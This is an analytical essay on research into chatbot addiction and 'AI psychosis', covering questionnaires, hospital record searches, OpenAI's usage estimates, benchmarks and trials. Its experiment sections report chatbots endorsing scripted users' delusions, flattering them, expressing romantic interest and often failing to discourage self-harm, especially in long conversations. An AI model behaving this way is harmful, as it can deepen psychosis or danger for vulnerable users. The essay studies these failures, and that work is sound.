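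### Addicted to friends

Researchers usually defend a new scale with statistics showing that people give similar answers a month later and that scores correlate with personality traits or other problem behaviour. Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020), in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, showed that such evidence proves little. They took well-known scales for social media addiction, one of which other researchers had adapted from a scale for alcohol craving, and replaced the references to Facebook and social media with "spending time with friends". For example, an item about spending more time on Facebook than intended became one about spending more time with friends than intended (Warren, 2020, *Are you addicted to spending time with your friends?*).

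The 37 questions performed reasonably well. When people answered them twice, four weeks apart, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Scores were also associated with personality and risk-taking in plausible directions. Satchell and colleagues then applied a scoring rule from the social media research, which counts people as addicted if they score at least 3 out of 5 on more than half of the items. That rule classified 69% of their 807 participants as addicted to their friends.

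On this scale, 3 means "neither agree nor disagree". A person who chose 3 for every question, out of indifference or boredom, would count as an addict. This is true even under the stricter rule that Satchell and colleagues took from the same research, which requires a score of at least 3 on every item.

The participants were volunteers, recruited mainly through British universities, and most were women, so the 69% doesn't describe the public. The parody still shows that accepted methods can produce an absurd result, but it doesn't rule out compulsive social media use. A researcher who required firm agreement and evidence of harm would avoid the absurdity and find far fewer addicts.

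### How the method changes the number

Researchers have surveyed gaming more thoroughly than any other supposed technology addiction, but their results still vary widely. *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder* (Darvesh, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2020), a review commissioned by the WHO, found 160 studies that used 35 different methods between them to identify internet gaming disorder, the provisional diagnosis in the DSM. Estimates of its prevalence in general populations ranged from 0.21% to 57.5%.

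*Global prevalence of gaming disorder* (Stevens, Dorstyn and colleagues, 2021) combined 53 studies with 226,247 participants in total and estimated the prevalence at 3.05%. The choice of questionnaire accounted for 77% of the variation between estimates. Among studies with stricter sampling, such as those that drew people at random from each part of a population, the estimate fell to 1.96%.

That drop is uncertain. The confidence interval around 1.96% runs from 0.19% to 17.12%, or from about one person in 500 to one in six, and includes the original 3.05%. Better sampling may well lower the estimated prevalence, but these studies can't show by how much.

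In a *Corrigendum* (2023), Stevens and colleagues lowered the overall figure slightly, to 2.96%, after removing two studies that should not have been included. Both studies had used percentiles to decide who had a problem. Percentiles are a poor basis for estimating prevalence, because a researcher who defines problem gamers as the top 5% of scorers will find that 5% of any group are problem gamers, even if everyone in the group is well.

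Selective publication can distort the estimates further. PsyPost's *More than 6% of young adults suffer from internet gaming disorder* describes a later analysis that put the prevalence among young adults at 6.1%. The results also suggested that journals had been more likely to publish high estimates than low ones, in which case the true figure is below 6.1%.

Researchers using the same questionnaire can choose different cut-offs. Young later produced a 20-item Internet Addiction Test and, according to Griffiths and Mamun, initially reserved the label "addict" for scores above 80 out of 100. They list three surveys in Bangladesh that used a cut-off of 50 and reported problem use or addiction in 24%, 27.1% and 32.6% of participants. A fourth, with a cut-off of 80, found severe use in 1.06%. Cut-offs can't explain all the variation, though, because a fifth survey also used 80 and classed more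 than 40% of both men and women as severely addicted.

### People who tick boxes for fun

Some people lie on questionnaires because it amuses them, and others tick boxes without reading. In one American study of teenagers, 99% of those who reported having an artificial limb turned out not to have one when researchers interviewed them in person.

Przybylski (2016), in *Mischievous responding in Internet Gaming Disorder research*, tested whether mischievous answers inflate the apparent rate of gaming problems. He surveyed 1,899 British adults and 10,009 people aged 18 to 24 in four countries. Alongside questions about symptoms, he asked whether they had played Semeron Online in the past year. No such game exists, but 1.47% of the first group and 2.27% of the second claimed to have played it. In the first group, these people reported about 1.6 symptoms on average, compared with 0.55 among everyone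 else. In the second, they reported about 1.5, compared with 0.68.

False answers from 2% of respondents can distort the estimate for a rare condition, though they would be negligible for a common one. Only 2.6% of the younger group, about 260 people, reported five or more symptoms, the DSM's threshold, while about 230 claimed to have played the imaginary game. If one in five of those 230 also reached the threshold, roughly 45 of the 260 apparent cases would be spurious. Przybylski reports averages, which don't show the actual overlap. His question also misses anyone who lied about their symptoms but not about the game.

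### Why most positive results can be false

A good questionnaire can mislead when the condition is rare, even if everyone answers honestly. Researchers measure a questionnaire's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who screen positive, and its specificity, the share of people without it who screen negative.

Suppose that 1% of chatbot users are truly addicted, and that a very good questionnaire has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of 10,000 users, 100 are addicted and 9,900 are not.

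| | Addicted | Not addicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen positive | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Screen negative | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 people who screen positive are addicted, or about 15%. The general formula, with each quantity as a fraction, is:

share of positives who have the condition = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

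A newspaper that treated the screening result as the prevalence would report that 5.85% of users are addicted, nearly six times the true figure. Even if nobody were addicted, the questionnaire would still classify 5% of users as addicted.

The same questionnaire would seem much more accurate in a clinic. If 20% of the people who came for an assessment were addicted, 82% of those who screened positive would be addicted. So a therapist could find the questionnaire reliable for years, while a researcher who used it on the general public would be wrong about most of the people who screened positive.

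Researchers can correct for these errors if they know the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity. With the numbers above, they could work back from 5.85% to the true 1%. But a small error in the assumed specificity can ruin the correction. If the specificity were 94% rather than 95%, false positives alone would produce about 6%, and the survey would be compatible with no addiction.

To measure specificity, clinicians have to interview some of the people who took the questionnaire, including some who screened negative, and decide independently who is ill. They can apply published criteria when the questionnaire is about gaming, but AI addiction has no agreed diagnosis, so nobody can say whether a chatbot questionnaire's specificity is 95% or 60%. Interviews would still be worth doing, because even without an agreed diagnosis a clinician can establish whether a person's work, sleep or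 relationships have suffered.

### The same dispute over ChatGPT

By 2025 researchers were applying these methods to chatbots. Maral and colleagues published a Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. Yankouskaya and colleagues argued that ChatGPT's immediate, personalised replies might lead some users from ordinary reliance into dependence. They called for research and did not estimate how many people were affected.

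Víctor Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues responded to concerns about ChatGPT addiction in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, which the rehab provider UKAT cites on its website. They counted at least four scales for measuring ChatGPT addiction or something similar. They found no convincing evidence that using ChatGPT caused the loss of control, distress and functional impairment that would justify the word "addiction". They also noted that new technologies have repeatedly caused similar alarm, and warned against treating ordinary behaviour as an illness.

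The history of internet addiction supports their criticism of the scales more than it supports the title of their paper. Sarah Hill, who flunked out of college after Character.AI took over her life, describes the sort of impairment they were looking for. One account can't validate a questionnaire, but it is a reason to keep looking for that impairment.

People who build scales reasonably reply that nobody can find out whether heavy chatbot use does harm without some way of measuring it. If researchers wait for proof of a disorder before they design a questionnaire, they may never get that proof. They can also use the scores to compare people, or to follow the same people over time, without diagnosing everyone above a certain score. Calling the behaviour "problematic use" leaves open whether it is an addiction.

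This defence works only if the questions about use are separate from the questions about harm. The questionnaire that Karthik Sarma's group is developing at UCSF illustrates the difficulty. One of its warning signs, doing worse at work or school, is functional impairment. Another, being unable to finish tasks without a chatbot, could describe a student who has stopped learning or an employee whose company has redesigned the job around AI. If both signs count towards one total, someone whose work is suffering can get the same score as someone whose job simply requires a chatbot.

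Most chatbot research also can't show whether heavy use or distress came first. The study of adolescents on UKAT's page is more informative because it followed the same people over time. It found that dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health. A few of the adolescents could still have been harmed, because a scale that groups contented enthusiasts with teenagers in serious trouble would make harm to the second group harder to detect.

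## Hospital records and company usage data

Unlike questionnaires, psychiatric records come from clinicians who have examined and diagnosed each patient, and researchers know how many patients the records cover. Researchers in Denmark and Tennessee have searched such records for signs that chatbots harmed patients. OpenAI has searched a far larger collection, its users' messages.

### The Danish search

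The psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region provides hospital, outpatient and emergency care for about 1.4 million residents. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Østergaard searched more than ten million notes that its staff had written about nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings such as "ChatJPT", after asking ChatGPT how people usually misspell its name, as Petrova recounts in *AI and mental health* (2026). The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

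They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients. Delusions had got worse in 11 of them. In six cases the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about ways to self-harm. Five patients with eating disorders had used it to fixate on calories. A few others had worse mania, or used the chatbot compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. Quoting all 38 as cases of "AI psychosis" therefore overstates the number of patients with worsening delusions more than threefold.

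The chatbot may have mattered little in some of these cases. A patient with anorexia can also count calories with an app or food labels. Someone who asks about methods of self-harm is already thinking about it, although a bad answer could still make things worse.

The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that looked constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. A psychiatrist has more reason to record that a chatbot encouraged a delusion than that it helped with a shopping list, and nobody measured whether the 32 got better. These numbers therefore don't show that harm slightly outweighs benefit.

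The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the 54,000, or about one in 1,400. That can't be the rate of harm, because the search could find only patients whose notes contained one of the search terms. Only one patient in 430 had a note that mentioned a chatbot, at a time when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. Many more of the region's patients must have used a chatbot, but staff did not routinely ask. The search terms also favoured a single brand.

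Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", and he is probably right that the search missed many. But he and his colleagues accept that some of the patients it found might have got worse anyway, which would make the count too high. They also had a professional stake in the result, because the study tested a hypothesis Østergaard had published in 2023. Readers from another hospital could have checked their judgements.

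Aarhus University reports a clear increase over time in notes that describe potential harm. Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff having become more aware of chatbots. The number of people using chatbots was also growing.

### The Vanderbilt search

The Vanderbilt team focused on psychosis. It posted *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* as a preprint in June 2026, and *JAMA Psychiatry* published the study in October. The team searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT", and kept only the 73 patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters read the notes and sorted the patients into groups.

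| Group | Patients | What the notes described |
|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis" | 28 | Psychosis that the raters connected with chatbot use |
| Neutral use | 17 | Chatbot use that did not seem to affect the illness |
| Delusions about AI | 28 | Delusions with AI in them, but no documented chatbot use |

The last group is as large as the first. A few of these patients may have used chatbots without telling anyone, but a journalist or a worried relative could easily have counted all 28 as cases of AI psychosis.

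The neutral group shows that some people with psychosis use chatbots without apparent harm. The raters connected the illness with the chatbot in 28 (62%) of the 45 patients with documented use. The share is probably much lower among all patients with psychosis who use chatbots, since clinicians are more likely to record chatbot use when it seems to matter.

First episodes were about twice as common in the "AI psychosis" group (61%) as among the patients with delusions about AI (29%). Julia Sheffield, a psychologist on the team, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which makes them vulnerable to a chatbot that offers them. Her explanation is plausible, but age could also contribute to the difference, since first-episode patients and heavy chatbot users both tend to be young. Clinicians may also take a fuller history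 from new patients and so hear about chatbot use more often.

The researchers also point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If cases had been equally likely in every month of the study, about 16 would have come after the release. The extra eight could mean that a more sycophantic model did more harm, but they could also reflect more users and greater awareness among clinicians. The update that OpenAI admitted was too sycophantic came in April 2025, nearly a year after the model's release. A monthly breakdown would test the sycophancy explanation better than a single split at May 2024.

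The 28 patients were about one in 7,700 of the 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt in those years. Most of those people presumably came for anxiety, depression or other conditions without psychosis. If 5,600 of them had psychosis, the 28 would be one in 200 of the patients who could have qualified. Both fractions depend on what clinicians wrote down.

Both hospitals' studies are better evidence that such cases occur than press reports are, because clinicians had diagnosed the patients and the researchers searched whole patient populations instead of waiting for volunteers. They are weaker evidence about what caused the cases, because the raters read a clinician's summary of what a patient or relative had said about a conversation. The four roles the Vanderbilt raters assigned to the AI are no more certain than those summaries.

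Neither study compared chatbot users with similar patients who did not use chatbots. Suppose 30% of patients with psychosis who use chatbots get worse within six months. That would be a possible sign of harm only if fewer of the similar non-users got worse, say 15%. A keyword search of records can't establish the rate for non-users, because a patient whose record never mentions ChatGPT may still use it heavily.

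### How OpenAI arrived at 0.07%

OpenAI doesn't have to rely on a clinician's note, because it has the conversations. Its much-quoted initial estimate, that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis or mania, comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which puts the share of messages with such signs at 0.01%. (The match with the Danish 0.07% is a coincidence. One figure covers a week among users in general, and the other covers almost three years among psychiatric patients.)

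OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe signs of distress in a conversation and how ChatGPT should reply. Outside clinicians reviewed the guides. OpenAI then used a detection system to estimate how many real conversations showed those signs. The guide for psychosis and mania also covers less severe signs, such as isolated delusions.

These are signs in text, and OpenAI does not report that any clinician examined the users. It acknowledges that a system sensitive enough to catch a useful share of real cases will also raise false alarms. A system that wrongly flagged only 0.07% of healthy users could produce OpenAI's entire estimate even if nobody were ill. It might flag a novelist drafting a paranoid character's monologue, for example. The system will also miss people whose messages show no signs of illness. A man who is convinced that his neighbours are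 poisoning him may never mention it to ChatGPT.

In a second estimate relevant to AI addiction, OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The guide for this category describes attachment at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to functional impairment. But a person can be unable to stop using a chatbot without being emotionally attached to it. David, the web developer who sometimes spent eight working hours a day on chatbots, might never have written anything affectionate to one.

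All these estimates describe users in autumn 2025, after OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default model. They don't show whether signs of psychosis were more common that spring, when GPT-4o was at its most agreeable. OpenAI warns that future figures may not be comparable with these, because its methods will change. To avoid that problem, it could run the same version of its detection system on samples from spring and autumn, if it still has the older conversations. A sharp fall from spring to autumn would be far more informative than the 0.07% figure alone.

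### Two large numbers that can't be compared

Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that estimates of half a million people come from applying OpenAI's 0.07% to the 800 million weekly users its chief executive had recently announced. The exact product is 560,000 people a week. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) use the same figure but caution that nobody outside the company has validated it and that it doesn't distinguish delusions associated with AI from other psychosis.

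How many of these 800 million people would become psychotic if chatbots had no effect at all? Across studies published between 2002 and 2017, an average of 26.6 adults in every 100,000 developed a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. Applied to ChatGPT's users, that gives:

800,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 213,000 first episodes a year

The statistical margin around the average is 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, which gives a total of 176,000 to 254,000. The real uncertainty is wider because the rate differs greatly by place, age and sex, and about four in five of the studies took place in Europe, while people use ChatGPT worldwide.

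OpenAI's weekly figure of 560,000 is not directly comparable with the annual total of 213,000 first episodes of psychosis, which is about 4,100 a week. OpenAI's figure includes anybody who shows possible signs in a given week, so someone who has been ill for 20 years can appear in it every week, despite having had only one first episode. It also includes mania and false alarms. Dividing one weekly figure by the other would therefore wrongly suggest that psychosis is more than 130 times as common among ChatGPT users as expected.

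A fairer comparison would be with all users who are already ill. Suppose that 0.5% of users, or four million people, have an illness that can cause psychosis or mania. If one in seven of them showed signs of it in a given week, the system would flag about 570,000 people even if chatbots had harmed no one.

It would be equally wrong to find this reassuring. If chatbots raised the number of first episodes among users by 10%, about 21,000 more people a year would develop a frightening and possibly lasting illness. Yet that would add only about 410 new patients a week to the 560,000 people OpenAI's system already flags. The expected number of first episodes, between 176,000 and 254,000 a year, is also too imprecise to reveal such an increase.

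A danger confined to heavy users would be even harder to detect. If 1% of users, or eight million people, talk to ChatGPT for hours every day, about 2,130 of them would have a first episode in a normal year. If heavy use doubled their risk, another 2,130 would have one, but the total for all users would rise by just 1%.

### Watching for a rise in admissions

Researchers can find out whether chatbots raise the rate of psychosis by counting every first episode, whatever its apparent cause, and checking whether there are more than there would have been without chatbots. This way, they don't have to decide which patients have AI-associated psychosis, which is the hardest judgement for raters.

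The easiest method is to follow first-episode admissions over time. Clinicians should already be able to see a very large effect, and Torous told Harvard that neither emergency departments nor outpatient clinics were seeing what the press described. They would not notice a small effect, however. At the average rate, a region of 1.4 million people would have about 370 first episodes a year, and chance alone would often move that total by 20 in either direction, and occasionally by nearly 40. A true increase of 10%, or 37 patients, could therefore be mistaken for chance variation.

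National figures cover more patients and vary less by chance. But cannabis use, migration, hospital funding and diagnostic habits also change, and any of them could raise or lower admissions by a few per cent. Researchers would learn more from who was admitted, where and when than from the total. If chatbots were responsible, the increase should be steepest in the age groups and places where intensive use grew fastest, and it might ease after companies made their models less agreeable.

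### Comparing patients with people who stayed well

A case-control study starts with people who have the illness and compares their past with that of similar people who don't. Researchers could ask everyone who arrives with a first episode how much they used chatbots a year before their symptoms began, and put the same question to people of the same age and sex from the same area. These results are invented:

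| | Heavy chatbot use | No heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| 200 patients | 40 | 160 |
| 400 people without psychosis | 40 | 360 |

The odds of heavy use are 40 to 160 among the patients and 40 to 360 among the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. When an illness is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so heavy users would be falling ill at a little over twice the rate of other people. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.4 to 3.6. A region the size of Central Denmark should see 200 new patients in about seven months, so such a study is feasible.

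An odds ratio of 2.25 would show an association, but loneliness, insomnia or cannabis might still explain it, so the researchers would have to measure these too. Relying on memory is also a problem, because a patient's family that has read about "AI psychosis" will try to recall chatbot use, while a healthy neighbour has no reason to. Chat logs would solve this problem and show whether the heavy use began before or after the first odd ideas.

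Logs from deluded users alone can't replace this comparison. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that chatbots frequently reinforced such users' beliefs. That is good evidence about how the conversations go. But the sample would not include users who received the same flattery without becoming deluded, and reading more messages from the same sample would not fix that.

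### Studies under way

In autumn 2026, UCSF was inviting patients at its psychiatric clinics to submit their chat logs for the study it had announced with Stanford, according to UCSF Magazine. The researchers will compare the logs with what they know of each patient's mental health, and look for changes in how much people write and which words they use when they are depressed, manic or psychotic. Karthik Sarma told López González that companies might use such markers to restrict access in a crisis or to alert a child's parents.

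Researchers could use the logs to check whether a patient's use rose before the symptoms or with them. They could also compare each patient's use at different times. If all-night conversations were much more common in the two weeks before an episode than in ordinary two-week periods, that would suggest they were either a trigger or an early symptom. Researchers can't estimate a rate for the population from this study, because everyone in it is already a psychiatric patient. Participants also have to volunteer their logs, and people with paranoid delusions may be the least willing to do so.

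In London, Hamilton Morrin has proposed searching anonymised patient records. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a plan to find out how often the notes mention chatbots, which groups of patients use them and for what. The team will also review records of people with psychosis for signs that chatbots brought on or worsened their symptoms. Unless clinicians start asking every patient about chatbot use, the team will face the same gaps in the notes as the Danish and Vanderbilt teams.

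Shah and Morrin, who described the London man's psychosis after he took psilocybin, call for studies that follow whole populations over time. These would record chatbot use before anyone fell ill, so hindsight could not bias the answers. The studies would have to be very large, because among 100,000 adults, about 27 would have a first episode in a year, and if one in 20 adults were heavy users, only one or two of those 27 would be heavy users. Studies in clinics for people with early warning signs would need far fewer participants. If 15% of such people became psychotic within two years, a group of 1,000 would include 150 cases, although the result might not apply to people at ordinary risk.

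Companies and health services could answer the question faster by working together. A company has records of how long each person talks to its chatbot and which version replies, and a health service records who later enters hospital. With users' consent, an independent body could match the two sets of records without giving either side the other's data. Companies often release a new model to some users before others. If the timing was unrelated to users' health, and those who got a more agreeable model first had more first episodes in the following months, existing illness would be an unlikely explanation.

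## Experiments on chatbots and their users

Researchers can run experiments without waiting for a company to release different models to different people. They can write the messages a deluded user might send and compare how several chatbots reply, or they can randomly assign volunteers to different chatbots and measure what changes. Both methods let researchers control the suspected cause, which they can't do in a case report or a records search.

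The results affect how credible the anecdotes are. Allan Brooks's logs would look like a rare exception if chatbots nearly always corrected delusions in tests, but if they often endorse them, other users have probably had similar conversations.

### Why chatbots agree with their users

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong, comes partly from how companies train chatbots. People compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer, and the company then adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) points out that people tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and may put comfort ahead of accuracy. Training can therefore reward agreement without anyone intending it to.

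In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 American adults discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one set up to agree with them, one to stay neutral and one to challenge them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

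### Tests with scripted delusions

Psychosis-bench, which Au Yeung and colleagues released in September 2025, consists of 16 scripted conversations with 12 user messages each. The user starts out lonely or curious, begins to see hidden connections, becomes certain of them and then proposes to act on them. The conversations cover eight stories, each with an explicit version and an implicit one, in which the user disguises a dangerous request as an ordinary question. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the chatbots' replies on whether they confirmed the delusion, helped with the harmful plan, or advised the user to seek help.

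On the first of these scores, 0 means that the reply challenged the delusion, 1 that it carried on without taking a side, and 2 that it agreed or elaborated. Most replies took a side, even though the eight models averaged 0.91. The standard deviation of 0.88 implies that they challenged the delusion in about 44% of replies and endorsed it in about 35%. They suggested seeking help in only 37% of the replies scored for it, and they did worse when the user disguised the request. Claude Sonnet 4 confirmed delusions least, with an average of 0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash most, with 1.34. GPT-5 scored 0.42 and the older GPT-4o 1.08.

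Elaine Shen and colleagues used clinicians instead of a model to rate the replies in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. In August 2025 they sent ChatGPT 79 messages containing psychotic symptoms and 79 similar messages without them, each in a fresh conversation. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4o and the free version that people could use without an account. Two clinicians rated the replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced them.

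With the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic messages as for the ordinary ones, compared with 14 times for GPT-4o and 9 times for GPT-5. The main analysis, which compared the versions within a single statistical model, gave a figure of about 26 for the free version. The title of Dolan's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (2026) wrongly presents this ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of ordinary messages got a poor reply, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying by 26 gives odds of 26 to 9, or a probability of 74%, which is about seven times as high. That would still be a very large difference, and the psychotic content is the likely reason for it because the ordinary messages were otherwise similar.

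Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that single messages may understate the problem, because models tend to perform worse in long conversations. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, tested models on real conversations instead. They took 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 of the users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. At each user message, they had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.1 then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, two of which, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence, are protective. Some of the results were:

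| Model | Endorses the delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
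| Original chatbot replies | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |

Every model endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had, but this comparison is misleading because Moore and colleagues had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot clearly showed the behaviour in question, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it endorsed the delusion in only 36.7% of cases when they ran it again. The original chatbots may also have had access to memories of earlier conversations, which the test left out. GPT-4o's second run is the fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4 still endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o did in that run.

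Long conversations weakened the safeguards. When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages before the excerpts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the automated scoring method matched human judgements only about 78% of the time. OpenAI, Google and the US National Science Foundation helped fund the work.

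### Do newer models do better?

Newer models usually do better, but GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. 404 Media describes a test with a simulated user whose delusions deepened over 116 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest in that test, and GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest. *SimAI* (2026), which used 42 simulated users, also put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of GPT-4o.

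The evidence on the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is mixed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 reinforced delusions less but remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back. It also reports that the same model can behave differently on the ChatGPT website and through the developer interface (API), so results from one may not apply to the other. Shen and colleagues used the website and found no clear difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Their confidence intervals were wide (6 to 37 for GPT-4o and 4 to 21 for GPT-5), so the study could have missed a real improvement.

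A model's ranking also depends on the test. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an isolated, sleep-deprived user who gradually became psychotic. Claude Sonnet 4, the best performer on Psychosis-bench, never treated the user's ideas as a possible mental health problem. Two versions of GPT-5.1 did, but they never advised him to take a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice on 28 of the 30 days, including day 3, when he had described only mild oddities.

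Sterna and colleagues regard Haiku's response as premature, and it could drive away a tired person who has had one strange thought. A test in which every user is becoming psychotic can't measure how often a model raises false alarms. This is another reason to include ordinary messages, as Shen and colleagues did. Sterna and colleagues also ran only one conversation per model, and a second run might have gone differently.

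### Trials with volunteers

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

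The type of chatbot made little difference. For the same amount of use, people with a voice version ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, but only by an estimated 0.03 to 0.11 points on scales of 1 to 4 or 1 to 5. Heavy use was still linked to greater loneliness and dependence after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores.

But the participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose partner left in the second week might have used ChatGPT more and felt lonelier, regardless of what it wrote. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people more or less lonely than they would have been. Four of the 11 authors worked at OpenAI. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), notes that the team registered its questions in advance, which makes it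 harder to drop a question later if the result is inconvenient.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring compulsive use. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, altered an open model's internal workings to make it friendlier or more distant. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100, and keener to seek AI companionship in future.

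Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers associate with addiction. For every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a distant one, one more person showed this pattern. A person could fit the pattern without any functional impairment, so it isn't a diagnosis of AI addiction. Friendliness had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, or on a measure of loneliness and social connection.

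After a month, belief that AI is actually conscious was also about 5 points higher out of 100 among people who used the friendly versions than among those who used the distant ones. A single conversation had no such effect. A shift of 5 points is a change of opinion, far from the delusions in the case reports, where many people were convinced that their chatbot was alive.

In 2026 Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effects of sycophancy by assigning 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The agreeable group rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the agreeable group spent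 no less time with other people.

The findings on certainty matter more for delusions. People with the agreeable chatbot were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one, and their certainty did not grow over the three weeks. Earlier experiments, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, had found that one sycophantic conversation could make political views more extreme. If agreement steadily strengthened everyone's beliefs, 12 conversations should have made people noticeably more certain. But each conversation ended after at most 20 turns, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier ones. The trial therefore did not test endless conversation or replies that draw on the user's history, which are two parts of the amplification spiral that Augustin and colleagues propose.

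### From a bad reply to an illness

The model tests show that chatbots can endorse delusions, sometimes frequently. This makes it more plausible that a chatbot contributed in a case such as Brooks's. But the tests use scripted messages, not a patient. The script stays the same whatever the chatbot writes, so the simulated user gets worse even if every reply is excellent. A real person might ignore the flattery, or might already be so ill that a better reply would make no difference.

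The trials involved real people, but not people like those in the case reports. Ms A had been awake for most of two nights and was grieving for her brother. Fang and colleagues' participants were paid volunteers who talked to ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. All 981 participants together spent about 2,400 hours in conversation over the four weeks, while Brooks alone spent about 300 hours.

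The trials were also too small to detect psychosis. At the average rate, 981 people would have about 0.02 first episodes in four weeks, and researchers would need roughly 490,000 participants to expect ten. So if a trial of this size reports no psychosis, that is no evidence that chatbots are safe. Nor is a small rise in loneliness or attachment evidence that they cause psychosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes the evidence on mental health as limited by small samples and a lack of long-term studies.

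### What researchers can ethically test

No ethics committee should let researchers give vulnerable people a highly sycophantic chatbot and encourage them to talk to it all night, even though researchers could learn much more that way. People can lose their jobs, their relationships or their lives to psychosis, and the participants would not benefit from the experiment. The right to withdraw would not protect them, because someone who had come to believe the chatbot was divine would see no reason to stop.

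A trial designed to reduce a possible harm is much easier to justify. Researchers can first test safer settings on simulated users. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusional language grew much less when the chatbot's replies took account of how delusional the user's messages had become. A company could then, without exposing anyone to more risk than they already face, randomly assign consenting users to its current model or the safer version and compare how many in each group later needed crisis care.

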